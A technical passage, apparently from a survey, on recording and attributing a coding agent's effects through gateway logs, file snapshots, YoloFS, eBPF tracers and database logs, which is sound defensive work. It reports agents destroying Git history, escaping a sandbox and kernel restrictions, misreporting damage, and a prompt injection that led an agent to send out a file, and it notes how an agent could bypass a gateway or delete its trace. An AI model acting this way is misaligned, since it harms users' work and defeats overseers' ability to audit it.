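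Someone reading the log afterwards may also notice a contradiction that the agent missed. Of the 95 failed runs Wang and colleagues examined, 68 contained evidence of the agent's mistake before the failure, and the agent acted on it in only 7. A language model annotated the runs and no human checked a sample, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

### One command that changes many files

A typical entry for a shell command contains the command, its printed output and its exit code, a number the program returns to indicate success or failure. An exit code of zero means only that the command reported no failure. The entry doesn't list the files that changed. In the refund example, an installation command could have altered the package manager's settings file without printing anything about it.

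The command's text may not reveal much either. If the agent runs `python fix.py`, the entry contains the script's name but not its code, and the agent can later edit or delete the script. Storing a copy of the script with the entry would preserve the instructions but not their results. Scripts can also start other programs that don't appear in the log. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a monitor in the operating system to recover one such chain of activity that was missing from the application's own trace.

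### Work that bypasses the gateway

Suppose the shop sends payments, database updates and emails through its gateway, while the harness edits files and runs commands directly. The gateway log then has calls for four of the seven effects: the two refunds, the change to the order and the email. It has no call for the change to the loyalty points, because a trigger inside the database made it. The edit to `labels.py` and the change to the settings file are also missing.

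An agent could also bypass the gateway to make a refund. If the payment provider's key is on the agent's machine, a short script can request the refund directly from the provider. Keeping the key only in the gateway prevents this, as long as the agent has no other credential that the provider would accept. Without these restrictions, an empty gateway log is poor evidence that the agent made no refunds.

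### What the log adds to system records

The gateway log contains the exact arguments of each call, which can help explain an effect. If the provider's ledger shows a refund of $84, the log can show whether the agent asked for $84, or asked for $48 and a later program changed the amount.

The gateway's log also contains attempts that had no effect. If an agent asked for a $480 refund and the gateway refused, the payment provider's ledger would not change, and the provider might never learn of the request. The user would probably still want to know, especially if the agent then tried to get the same amount through several smaller refunds.

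**A shared id can connect the log to the changed system.** The Model Context Protocol document on tracing says a request can carry a `traceparent` value in its `_meta` field. This value contains the ids of the whole trace and of the operation that made the request. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026), the documentation for a programming package that implements this, says the value joins client and server work into a single trace.

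The trace id helps with attribution only if it is passed beyond the MCP server. The payment server must send it to the provider, and the provider must store it with the refund. Searching the ledger for the trace id would then return both refunds, even though the calls had different call ids and only one received an answer. Without a shared id, an investigator would have to match calls to refunds by time and amount, which becomes unreliable when several agents use the same account.

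The harness usually supplies the trace id, so a faulty or compromised harness could attach an id from another task. The gateway can guard against this by assigning its own id to each task, passing that id to the system being changed, and logging it beside the harness's id.

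## File changes: snapshots, layered filesystems and version control

Suppose the agent in the refund example edited `labels.py` with its editing tool, and an installation command it ran in the shell changed the package manager's settings file. The gateway log would miss both changes. Several kinds of software keep earlier versions of files, mostly so people can undo mistakes, and comparing those versions with the current files can show what the agent changed.

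### Checkpoints made by the editing tools

Claude Code creates a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt. Before one of its editing tools changes a file, Claude Code saves a copy of the old contents, which the user can restore later. A program can compare the saved copy of a file such as `labels.py` with the current version and list exactly which lines changed.

There would be no saved copy of the settings file, because checkpoints do not track files modified by shell commands, according to Anthropic's current documentation. *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build their own agents, gives `echo > file.txt` and `sed -i` as examples of commands that the checkpoints miss. `sed -i` edits a file in place, much as the editing tool does, but if an agent used it on `labels.py`, no copy of the old script would be saved either.

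The checkpoints also usually omit edits by subagents, and they omit the user's own edits unless those affect a file the session also changed. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session, and by default it deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. If a customer complained two months after the refund, the copy of the old `labels.py` would probably be gone.

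Other coding agents have similar limits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents and found that Cursor and VS Code Copilot could also restore only changes made with their built-in tools. Codex had no restore feature, and Gemini CLI and OpenCode relied on Git.

### Git and its history folder

Git is a version control system, a program that keeps a history of a project's files. Each entry, called a commit, saves the state of the files that Git tracks in the project folder (the repository). Git compares the files themselves, so it would show the edit to `labels.py` whether the agent used an editing tool or `sed -i`. It would miss the settings file, which is in the home directory, outside the repository.

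Git also skips files inside the repository that match the patterns in a file named `.gitignore`. Zhong and colleagues point out that these are often the sensitive or large files. For example, many projects ignore `.env`, which typically contains passwords and access keys, so Git would report no change if an agent overwrote it. Tracking every file an agent can reach would close this gap, but it would take a lot of time and storage, because Git has to scan the folders for changes and store a separate copy of each changed file.

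A comparison with the last commit also includes anything the user has changed since then. If the user had already half-fixed `labels.py` before calling the agent, Git would show the user's edits and the agent's as one set. Committing immediately before the task avoids this and protects the user's work from `git reset --hard` and `git clean`, which can delete uncommitted changes that Git cannot restore. In one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, Gemini CLI ran both commands and deleted 11.5 hours of work.

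Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder, `.git`, which an agent can usually delete or overwrite. Claude Code once ran a deletion command from the top of a repository instead of a subfolder, and destroyed `.git` along with at least 76 commits that the user had not copied to a server. In another case, Gemini CLI deleted a backup of the history during a cleanup, and the user could recover it only from a filesystem snapshot. Copying commits to a server helps if the server blocks the agent from replacing them, since some agents have rewritten the history on the server too.

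### Public reports of damaged files

How much these gaps matter depends on how and where agents damage files. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026: 205 GitHub issues, 31 social media posts, 25 posts in product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. They classified 158 as incidents with confirmed damage, 49 as exploits that demonstrated an attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

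The analysis covered the 207 incidents and exploits, and each percentage excludes reports that lacked the relevant information. The damage extended outside the project in 42% of cases: 16% involved system files, 13% home directories and 13% secrets such as access keys. Git would normally miss all of these. Shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage, which edit-tool checkpoints would miss.

In the bug reports that described the agent's reaction, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the damage and apologised, and 11%, in the researchers' words, lied about what had happened. For example, one agent erased a file's contents and claimed that no problems had occurred. A bug report can show that such a claim was false, but it can rarely show that the agent knew this.

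These shares can't be taken as rates for agents in general, because the collection is not a random sample. Zhong and colleagues excluded duplicates and cases where the agent correctly carried out a destructive request, but they give no search terms. The collection includes only problems that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing. Agents that repair their own mistakes seldom cause a bug report, so the 68% could be too high. It could also be too low, because the collection omits damage that neither the agent nor the user noticed.

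The other two figures are probably too high. Users who can undo a bad edit by returning to a checkpoint have little reason to report it, which would inflate the share of damage from shell commands. The 42% includes attacks by security researchers, who often target secrets. Even so, the collection contains enough cases of lost home directories and corrupted settings to show that recording only the project folder is inadequate.

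### Snapshots of a whole filesystem

A filesystem is the software that organises stored data into files and folders. The filesystems ZFS and Btrfs can save a snapshot without copying every file, because they keep the old data when a program writes something new. Snapshots of the project and the home directory would capture the edit to `labels.py` and the change to the settings file, whichever tool or command made them.

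Snapshots would also capture changes the agent didn't make. While the agent worked, the user's browser might have saved its history and a mail program might have downloaded messages. A comparison of the two snapshots would list these changes alongside the agent's without showing which were which. Running the agent on a separate machine would remove most of the unrelated changes, although background programs would still write files there.

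Zhong and colleagues also note that such snapshots cover only the parts of the filesystem chosen in advance. ZFS and Btrfs use their own disk formats, so a user whose files are on another filesystem has to move them first. According to *Design and implementation*, a web page about Zhong and colleagues' system, YoloFS, these snapshots mainly serve archives and backups, and returning to one is destructive. Doing so discards whatever came later, including the evidence of what went wrong, so anyone who wants to know what an agent did needs to save the damaged state first.

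### OverlayFS and the agent's own layer

OverlayFS, a Linux filesystem, can separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. It places a writable upper layer over a read-only lower layer and presents the two as one set of folders. When a program first changes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS copies the file into the upper layer and applies the change there. When a program deletes a file from the lower layer, OverlayFS hides the file by adding a marker to the upper layer.

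If only the agent's commands run in this combined view, the upper layer contains only the changes those commands make. The user's browser keeps writing to the ordinary filesystem. In the refund example, the upper layer would contain the new versions of `labels.py` and the settings file if the view included the home directory. The originals would remain in the lower layer for comparison.

The upper layer shows the net change but not the steps that led to it. After forty commands, it would not show which one changed the settings file, or that the agent had created a file and later deleted it. A renamed file appears as a new file in one place and a deletion in another. OverlayFS normally has to copy the whole file to rename it, even though its contents stay the same.

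Freezing the upper layer after each command and putting a new one on top would keep each command's changes in a separate layer, but OverlayFS would have to search more layers to find a file. The list of layers can also exceed a length limit in the Linux kernel. In a test by Zhong and colleagues, this caused OverlayFS to fail at about 50 snapshots, a number that a long session could reach.

### How YoloFS records each command

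Zhong and colleagues designed YoloFS to keep a separate record for each command without adding layers. The name refers to "YOLO mode", in which users let an agent act without asking for permission. YoloFS consists of a filesystem in the Linux kernel and a command-line program. The harness passes each of the agent's commands to this program, which runs the command with YoloFS as its entire filesystem, so file operations by any script the command starts also go through YoloFS.

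When a command creates a file, YoloFS puts it in a store under a number. When a command opens an existing file to change it, YoloFS puts a copy in the store in the same way and leaves the original unchanged. Zhong and colleagues call this staging.

The kernel also keeps an override tree in memory, which maps each affected path (a file's name and location) to one of three things:

- a numbered file in the store
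- an original file or folder, possibly one from a different path
- nothing, if the agent deleted or moved what was there

If a path has no entry, the agent sees the original file. YoloFS renames something by changing only the tree, without copying the contents.

Each time the tree changes, YoloFS appends an entry to a session journal. The entry records whether the agent staged, deleted or renamed something, and what each affected path pointed to before. After each command, the command-line program adds a marker to the journal, so the entries between two markers belong to one command. If a later command changes a file that is already in the store, YoloFS makes another copy, which preserves the version from before the marker.

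At the end of the session, the program replays the journal entries in order, rebuilds the override tree and compares each path in it with the original filesystem. This gives the net change, which the user can accept or reject. To show the changes from a single command, the program needs only the entries between that command's markers. For each path, the first of these entries gives the state before the command, and applying them in order gives the state after it.

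### Six system calls and their net change

Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a folder `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. An agent's command makes six system calls:

| System call | Journal entry | Override tree afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open `a/x` and empty it | Stage `a/x` as file 1; previously the original `a/x` | `a/x` is file 1 |
| Write new text to the open file | None | No change |
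| Delete `a/y` | Delete `a/y`; previously the original `a/y` | `a/x` is file 1; `a/y` is nothing |
| Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | Rename `a/x` to `a/y`; previously file 1 and nothing | `a/x` is nothing; `a/y` is file 1 |
| Create the folder `c` | Stage `c` as folder 2; previously nothing | As above, and `c` is folder 2 |
| Rename `a` to `c/b` | Rename `a` to `c/b`; previously the original `a` and nothing | `a` is nothing; `c` is folder 2; `c/b` is the original `a`, except that `c/b/x` is nothing and `c/b/y` is file 1 |

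The replay shows the user that the folder `a` has moved to `c/b`, that `x` is gone and that `y` has new contents. The agent now sees `y` and `z` in `c/b`. There is no entry for `z` because it moved with the folder. The original `a` on the disk still contains all three files, and the move happens there only if the user accepts the changes.

The net change describes `y` as modified, although the agent never edited the original `y`. The agent wrote new text to `x`, deleted `y` and renamed `x` to `y`. Someone deciding whether to keep the result may not care, but an investigator tracing where the text in `y` came from would need the journal. The journal would also record the creation and deletion of a temporary file such as `tmp.csv`, which the net change omits.

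The journal is not a complete log of file activity. Writing to a file that is already open adds no entry, so the journal does not show how many times a command wrote to it. YoloFS records each access that it blocks or asks the user about, but not the reads that its rules already allow. The markers separate commands only by time. If a command leaves a program running in the background, a later change by that program can appear under the next command. Identifying which program made a change requires a trace from the operating system.

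An agent can use the markers to return to an earlier state and undo its own mistakes. YoloFS then adds another marker and keeps the abandoned entries, so the user can still see what the agent tried. The agent's commands cannot reach the journal on the original filesystem, and the kernel blocks them from accepting the staged changes. This protection is stronger than Git's, but it depends on the agent staying inside YoloFS. One of the 290 reports describes how Claude Code got past a list of forbidden paths, a sandbox and a kernel restriction to complete its task.

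### Tests with hidden damage

To see whether agents would use this information, Zhong and colleagues created 11 small projects in which a routine command also did hidden damage. For example, a program meant to check code for errors deleted source files. Some commands ran a script that the agent could read, while others ran a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source code. The agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a list of changed files after each command but no instruction to look for damage.

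The agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one of them, a command meant to format the code rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent restored the earlier state and only then read the script, which it called destructive. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the tasks. In the other, it decompiled the program first and asked the user whether to run it.

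The agent saw the changes in the other three tasks too, but it thought they were part of the job:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent noted the deletion and treated it as normal.
- An installation script replaced `config.json` and `.env` with default settings. The agent considered the new contents safe and expected.
- A program for fixing configuration files reset two of them. The agent read both and accepted them as corrections.

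The agent could already see the relevant changes but didn't know what the user wanted to keep, so a better record of the files would not have helped here. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them. But a program stood in for the user in these tests, so they don't show how often a person would spot the problem. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which kept the lists of changes short. In a separate speed test that included building the Linux kernel, the user would have had more than 100,000 files to accept.

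Zhong and colleagues also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of them with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it needed the user's permission an average of 0.4 times per task, down from 0.9, because YoloFS required permission for access to files outside the project instead of for most shell commands. Codex also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. The high success rate suggests that the agent rarely undid changes it should have kept, although such simple tasks gave it little reason to undo anything.

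YoloFS had little effect on speed. When reading or writing a 1 GB file already in the store, it stayed within 2% of ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, while OverlayFS was up to 23% slower. This test excluded the time needed to copy the file into the store. In the kernel test, which included repeated edits and rebuilds, YoloFS matched ext4 except for an extra 3.5 seconds to accept all the changes at the end. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. The measurements show less about disk space, which could become a problem if many commands changed the same large file and YoloFS kept a copy for each.

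### BranchFS and DeltaBox

BranchFS and DeltaBox support agents that try several solutions and keep the best one, so they are designed mainly to save and restore states quickly rather than to show what each command did.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes BranchFS, which gives each attempt its own branch. A branch is a folder with copies of the files that the attempt changed and markers for those it deleted. Creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds, whether the project had 100 files or 10,000. Accepting a 1 KB change took 317 microseconds, and a 1 MB change took 2.1 milliseconds.

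Like the upper layer in OverlayFS, a branch contains the total change, so it can show the effects of individual commands only if the harness creates a new branch for each. When an attempt fails, BranchFS deletes the attempt's folder, which removes the record of what changed. BranchFS can also miss changes made through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) if the link leads outside the branch.

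The two teams got widely different results when they measured how fast BranchFS reads and writes. Wang and Zheng found that reads in its fastest mode ran at 82% of the ordinary filesystem's speed. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated sequential reads were 62% slower than on ext4, and that BranchFS added more than two minutes to a 20-second build. Zhong's team read the data in much smaller pieces, which probably explains part of the difference. They were also testing a competitor to their own system.

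DeltaBox saves the memory of the agent's running programs together with the files. After an action, it freezes the current file layer and adds a new one, using a modified version of OverlayFS that can switch layers while programs are running. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average. The agent did not have to wait, because the checkpoint was made while the model was producing its next response. Returning to an earlier state took 1.86 milliseconds. The file layers accounted for only 0.07 milliseconds of the checkpoint and 0.19 milliseconds of the return, so most of the time was spent on the programs' memory.

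If the harness makes a checkpoint after every action, each frozen layer contains the file changes from one action. An investigator could use the layers to work out what each action did, but Zhong and colleagues note that DeltaBox does not present this information itself. DeltaBox covers only the files in the task's repository, so it would miss the settings file in the refund example. It also cannot undo changes on other systems. Dong and colleagues say that reversing a database write, for example, requires support from the database.

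## Operating-system traces and how they are tied to the agent

An operating-system trace can identify the program that changed a file, even when YoloFS lists the change under the wrong command. The trace can also record activity that changes no files, such as starting a test or connecting to another machine.

### What a tracer collects

A tracer records the system calls that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has long had an audit system that does this, and a command called `strace` that follows one program and logs its calls. Three tracers designed for agents, AgentSight, AgentLoupe and Agent-Warden, instead use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel without changing the kernel's source code.

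An eBPF program attaches to a hook, a point in the kernel or in an application, and runs whenever execution reaches that point. *eBPF Documentation* lists predefined hooks, including ones for system calls and network events. Developers can add their own almost anywhere, using a kprobe in the kernel or a uprobe in an application. Before the kernel accepts an eBPF program, a verifier examines every path through the code. It rejects programs that might never finish, read uninitialised variables or access memory out of bounds. These checks protect the kernel from crashing but do not establish that a tracer records the right things.

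An eBPF program can store the data it collects in maps, which are tables that ordinary programs can also read. Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights, so an agent with only ordinary user rights usually can't interfere with the tracer itself.

Three kinds of call matter most for an agent's effects:

| Call | Main contents of the entry | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
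| Start a program | The program, its arguments and the process that started it | The installation command, but no test program |
| Open or write a file | The file's path and the process | `labels.py` and the package manager's settings file |
| Connect to a host | The network address and the process | The harness's connection to the gateway |

An entry showing that a file was opened for writing does not prove that the file changed. Bühler and colleagues logged the opening but left out most later calls on the open file to keep the log manageable. Cui and colleagues placed Agent-Warden's hooks where a call returns, so it counts a write only if the call succeeded and transferred at least one byte. Neither log would contain the new lines of `labels.py`, so recovering them still requires a snapshot.

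### Tying events to a session

A computer's other programs make system calls too, so the first step in attribution is to separate the agent's calls from theirs. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that agents use, explains why this is often possible. When the model requests a tool, the harness starts a new process to run it. The kernel records which process started which, so a tracer can begin with the harness and follow its child processes, their children and so on.

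King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, simplified this by running each session in its own container, an isolated environment with its own processes. A copy of `strace` in each container followed every process descended from the first. They checked the separation in 30 sessions, run three at a time, and none of the 8,240 recorded events carried the tag of a concurrent session.

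This method needs a container or similar boundary in place before the agent starts. King and colleagues exclude agents that were already running when the tracer started, agents built into code editors, and agents launched directly on a shared machine. They also assume that the agent doesn't interfere with the tracer. Their `strace` log was inside the container, so an agent with sufficient permissions might be able to edit it.

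Even perfect separation of events shows only which session each event came from. An average session in the study's main collection produced about 3,500 events, and a user who finds an unexpected file change among them will want to know which of the model's responses led to it.

### AgentSight: ancestry, timing and arguments

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the model's traffic together with the system calls. The traffic between the harness and the model provider is encrypted, but the harness handles the plain text before encrypting a request and after decrypting a response. AgentSight copies the text at those points by placing uprobes on the encryption library's read and write functions. Other probes record program starts, file openings and network connections, and a filter in the kernel discards events from processes that do not descend from the agent.

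AgentSight then uses three signals to link a response to the events it caused:

- **Ancestry:** the process that made the call descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the call came soon after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the call.

The two file changes in the refund example show why one signal is not enough. Suppose the model requests the installation command and the harness starts a shell with that command 50 milliseconds later. All three signals link the shell to the request. Twenty seconds later, the package manager changes its settings file. Only ancestry connects this change to the command, because the time window has closed and the file does not appear in the model's response.

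The edit to `labels.py` could present the opposite problem. If the harness writes the file itself, it starts no new process, so ancestry leads only to the harness, which makes all such edits. The timing and file name can still identify the right response. But if two subagents receive responses within the same half-second and both mention `labels.py`, the signals may fit either one. Zheng and colleagues say the signals "definitively establish" causes, but they do not explain how AgentSight resolves conflicts between signals, and they did not measure how often its links were correct.

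The AgentSight evaluation instead includes three case studies. In one, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a local file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from fetching the page to sending the file, and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged trace and correctly identified the behaviour as suspicious. A person could also read 37 entries more easily than 521, but the study doesn't report whether merging lost or misplaced anything. Merging helps less with larger jobs. The trace of six agents working together on a software project still had 3,153 events after merging.

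AgentSight has since become a tool that anyone can install. According to its documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, some agents, including Claude Code, contain their own copy of the encryption library, so the tracer has to locate the library's functions inside the agent's program file. AgentSight can't use eBPF to trace agents in editors such as Cursor, so it reads the session files that the agent's own software wrote. Its live view also falls back to such files when it lacks administrator rights. Someone using AgentSight as an independent check on an agent therefore has to know whether the data came from eBPF or from the agent's session files.

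The recordings also need protection. They can contain prompts, responses and file paths, and eunomia-bpf advises users to treat them as sensitive. By default, AgentSight saves a recording in the current folder, which may be the project folder the agent is working in. Linux generally lets anyone with write access to a folder delete the files in it, so the agent might be able to delete the recording even if an administrator account owns it.

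### AgentLoupe: labels that stay with files

Ancestry and timing both fail to link an effect to the agent when the effect comes long after the agent has finished. Suppose a user asks an agent for a sales summary every hour. The agent writes a script, `summary.sh`, adds a line to the table of cron, the standard Linux scheduler, and exits. An hour later, cron starts the script, which creates `summary.csv`. The script's parent is cron, not the agent, and the delay is thousands of times longer than AgentSight's window. The file name might match the model's response, but AgentSight would already have discarded the event because it came from outside the agent's process tree.

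*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases by labelling the things an agent touches. It also reads the model traffic through uprobes. When it detects a new, independent prompt, it labels the process thread that sent the prompt with a new number. The label then spreads by fixed rules. A new process inherits the label of the process that started it. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label, as does any process that later opens or executes the file. Sockets, the endpoints of network connections, can also carry labels.

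With label 12, the sales summary would go through these steps:

| Event | What receives label 12 |
|---|---|
| The harness sends the user's request to the model | The harness |
| The harness starts a shell | The shell |
| The shell writes `summary.sh` and the scheduled job | Both files |
| An hour later, cron opens its table | Cron |
| Cron starts a new shell, which runs the script | The new shell |
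| The script writes `summary.csv` | `summary.csv` |

AgentLoupe stores a file's label under the file's inode, the kernel's record of that file, so the link does not depend on the filename. An investigator who searches for label 12 would find both the original request and the new file, without guessing from timing.

Bao and colleagues tested this path with a malicious scheduled job. Using 165 log entries, AgentLoupe traced the job's later network connection to the session that had created the job. In a second test, one session saved an instruction in a file and a later, separate session followed it. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

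The first test also suggests that the labels have limited precision. Its entries covered five exchanges with the model, all in one chain, so the label would narrow the search only to those five. The investigator would need the contents or times of the entries to find the exchange that produced the script.

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight could not have made either connection. This follows from AgentSight's published design, but they leave a direct comparison of such cases in the same environment to future work.

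### Agent-Warden: one mark for processes and files

Agent-Warden also follows files to processes outside the agent's tree, but it does not read model traffic. Its mark means that a process or file has some connection with the monitored agent, without saying which request or response was responsible. If m(x) is 1 for a marked process or file and 0 otherwise, each event that carries influence from x to y updates the mark as

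m(y) ← m(y) OR m(x).

Cui and colleagues apply this when a process starts another, writes a file or reads one. A renamed file keeps its mark. Under an unusual fourth rule, an exiting process passes its mark to its parent. This preserves the connection when an agent uses a short-lived helper program, but it can mark a parent that never used the helper's output.

In a test of Agent-Warden, a script started by the agent wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script then read the file with `cat` and wrote to a log. Agent-Warden recovered the whole chain in all 30 runs with each of two storage methods on each of two machines. The test also included a background program that read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work ended.

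The marks disappear when the computer restarts, and the kernel may discard them earlier if it runs short of memory. A mark could easily be gone before a monthly job next runs. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which are also held in memory, so a restart would presumably break the same link there unless something restored the labels.

Agent-Warden does not track network connections or data that programs exchange through pipes, which pass one program's output directly to another. Like inotify, it also misses changes made through memory-mapping.

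### How much tracing slows an agent

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on each of three tasks three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues later measured both tools on similar tasks, with five runs per setting, and included a version of AgentLoupe that did not spread labels. The table shows how much longer the tasks took with tracing:

| Task | AgentSight (Zheng and colleagues) | AgentSight (Bao and colleagues) | AgentLoupe without label spreading | AgentLoupe |
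|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

AgentSight's advertised overhead of less than 3% is the average for three tasks, which had overheads of 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, so two of the three exceeded it. The differences between the tools are hard to interpret because an agent rarely takes the same time twice. Bühler and colleagues compared ten monitored runs with ten unmonitored runs for each of 12 combinations of model and task. The standard deviation of the run time ranged from 7% to 85% of the median, and in 8 of the 12 comparisons the monitored runs were faster, which monitoring can't plausibly have caused. The team calculated that it would need between 30 and 18,200 runs per setting to detect the differences it saw.

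Three or five runs can therefore show that tracing doesn't make agents dramatically slower, but not whether the slowdown is 3% or 5%. The compilation result is probably more reliable, since most of that work doesn't depend on the model's response time. A compiler starts many processes and opens many files, and AgentLoupe has to check or update a label each time.

Agent-Warden timed 90 rounds of a synthetic workload that repeatedly created processes and read, wrote and renamed files. Completion times rose by 0.2% to 1.1% on one machine and 3.5% on the other. The test ran without a model, which removes most of the random variation but makes the result less representative of normal agent use.

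### Too many links or too few

Labels can spread much further than the agent's influence. In the sales-summary example, cron receives label 12 when it opens its table, and any process it starts afterwards inherits that label. A backup job the user set up years ago could then appear to come from the agent, as could every file it writes.

*HADES* (2024), which describes a system for detecting attacks on company networks, explains that tracers often treat every input to a long-running process as a possible cause of all its later outputs. A scheduler, browser or database server can therefore connect thousands of unrelated events. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) reports that the resulting graphs can have more than a million links, while a survey of technical managers who handled security monitoring products suggested that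 10 to 100 would be ideal.

Agent-Warden's exit rule could make the spread of marks worse. When a process outlives its parent, Linux assigns it a new parent, sometimes systemd, the program that starts most background services on many Linux systems. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the exit rule may then mark systemd instead of the process that started the helper. Because new processes inherit marks, services that systemd started afterwards would be marked too. The update rule has no step that removes a mark.

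Removing labels sooner limits their spread but loses real connections. *Marlin* (2024), another attack-detection system, removes labels after a set time or number of steps. If AgentLoupe's labels expired after 30 minutes, the backup job would no longer inherit label 12 from cron, but the hourly summary would no longer inherit it either.

AgentLoupe has more selective controls. A new prompt starts a new label, an older label cannot replace a newer one, and a label from one session cannot transfer to a process in another. AgentLoupe records the refused transfers as links between labels so an investigator can follow them. Users can also set an expiry time or exclude particular paths. These controls would help keep two agent sessions apart but seem less suited to the backup job, which has no newer label of its own to protect it.

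Missed links are just as serious. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) points out that a missing event can cut a connection and hide an important flow of information, while a false one can implicate an innocent process. Two rates would describe how well a tracer balances these errors. If C is the set of true causal links and R is the set the tracer records, then

wrong-link rate = |R \ C| / |R|

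missed-link rate = |C \ R| / |C|,

where R \ C contains the links in R that are not in C, and the vertical bars count them. A tracer that linked everything on the machine to the agent would have a missed-link rate of zero, but its record would be useless.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not quantified either kind of error. Their two case studies began with a known chain and checked whether AgentLoupe found it. Agent-Warden's repeated runs did much the same. Such tests can reveal a missed link, but they give little indication of how many unrelated files would be labeled during a normal week on a busy computer. A better test would mix agent tasks with scheduled jobs and a person's own work, with the true cause of each change known in advance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing agents' evidence and actions, found no benchmark that evaluated the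 complete chain.

Until such measurements exist, a label is better evidence of where to look than of who was responsible. An investigator can follow label 12 from `summary.csv` back to the script and read the line in the scheduler's table. For the backup job, the investigator would trace the label to cron and then to a table entry that existed before the agent started.

### Effects on other machines

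A trace covers only the machine it runs on. When a program connects to a remote service, the entry contains the network address but not what the service did with the request. Programs often keep connections open and reuse them, so in the refund example the harness could send both refund requests over one connection. The trace would then show one connection, although the payment provider made two refunds.

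A tracer that reads text before encryption, as AgentSight does, could in principle record both requests and any answers. Its record would provide much the same evidence as a gateway log, and would likewise leave it unclear whether an unanswered request took effect. AgentLoupe's socket label does not help either, because it stays in the local kernel and is not added to the message.

Running the database on the agent's machine would only partly solve this. A tracer there could record the database server writing to its files, but the server handles requests from many programs and may write their changes together. The trace would not show which of those writes changed the order or loyalty-points rows, but the database's own log can show this.

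## Database changes: transaction logs, triggers and branches

In the refund example, the agent changed the row for order 4182 in the shop's database, and a trigger then changed a row of loyalty points. The database records both changes in the log it uses for recovery. A team can also have the agent work on a copy of the data and compare the copy with the original before accepting any changes.

### From the write-ahead log to readable events

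PostgreSQL, an open-source database, keeps its tables in files on disk but makes changes in memory first, where a crash would erase them. It therefore writes a description of each change to a write-ahead log. According to PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the central rule is that this description must reach permanent storage before the data files change. After a crash, the database replays the log. Training material from Postgres Pro says each entry contains enough information to repeat the change.

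PostgreSQL relies on the log for recovery, so it records changes there even when a trigger or a script made them. It does not log changes to temporary or "unlogged" tables.

The entries describe changes to storage, which few people could read as orders and customers. Change data capture translates them. PostgreSQL's version is logical decoding, which PostgreSQL's *Logical Decoding Concepts* defines as extracting all persistent changes to a database's tables into an easily understood format. It works in four steps:

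1. The operator creates a replication slot, a named position in the log, and PostgreSQL keeps the log from that point on. It can also export a snapshot of the database as it stood at exactly that position.
2. The agent's changes enter the log as part of a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all.
3. Once the transaction commits, an output plugin converts its entries into text or another format.
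4. A program reads the result, and the slot moves forward.

A sample transaction record in the PostgreSQL source code begins with `BEGIN 693` and ends with `COMMIT 693`, where 693 is the transaction id. A line between them gives the table, the operation `INSERT` and the value of each column. Every change also has a log sequence number, its position in the log. Debezium, an open-source program for change data capture, turns a stream of such changes into structured events with separate fields for the operation, the row before and after the change, the transaction id and the position.

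### The order and the loyalty points

Suppose the shop's trigger takes back one loyalty point for every dollar of an order whose status becomes "refunded", and the customer had 620 points. The agent's call sends one statement to the database, which changes the status of order 4182. With full logging of old values, the stream would contain two events:

| Field | Order event | Loyalty event |
|---|---|---|
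| Operation | Update | Update |
| Row | Order 4182 | The customer's points |
| Before | Status "paid" | 620 |
| After | Status "refunded" | 500 |
| Transaction id | 81520 | 81520 |
| Position | 0/5A21C08 | 0/5A21D40 |

PostgreSQL runs a trigger inside the transaction that fired it, so the trigger's changes share a transaction id with the original change. This id links the loyalty points to the agent's call, although the gateway log records only the order. It doesn't prove that a trigger added the points, because the agent could have sent two statements in one transaction. An investigator can check the gateway log and the trigger's code to determine which happened.

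The loyalty event also shows a problem the agent may not know about. The user wanted to refund one $48 item, but the trigger took back points for the whole $120 order.

Some indirect effects occur in later transactions. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a single web request that sets off business logic, which starts background jobs, calls other services, writes files and changes a database. If a nightly job lowered the customer's membership level because of the missing points, that change would have a different transaction id. An investigator would need to know how the job works to connect the change to the refund.

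### What the event stream leaves out

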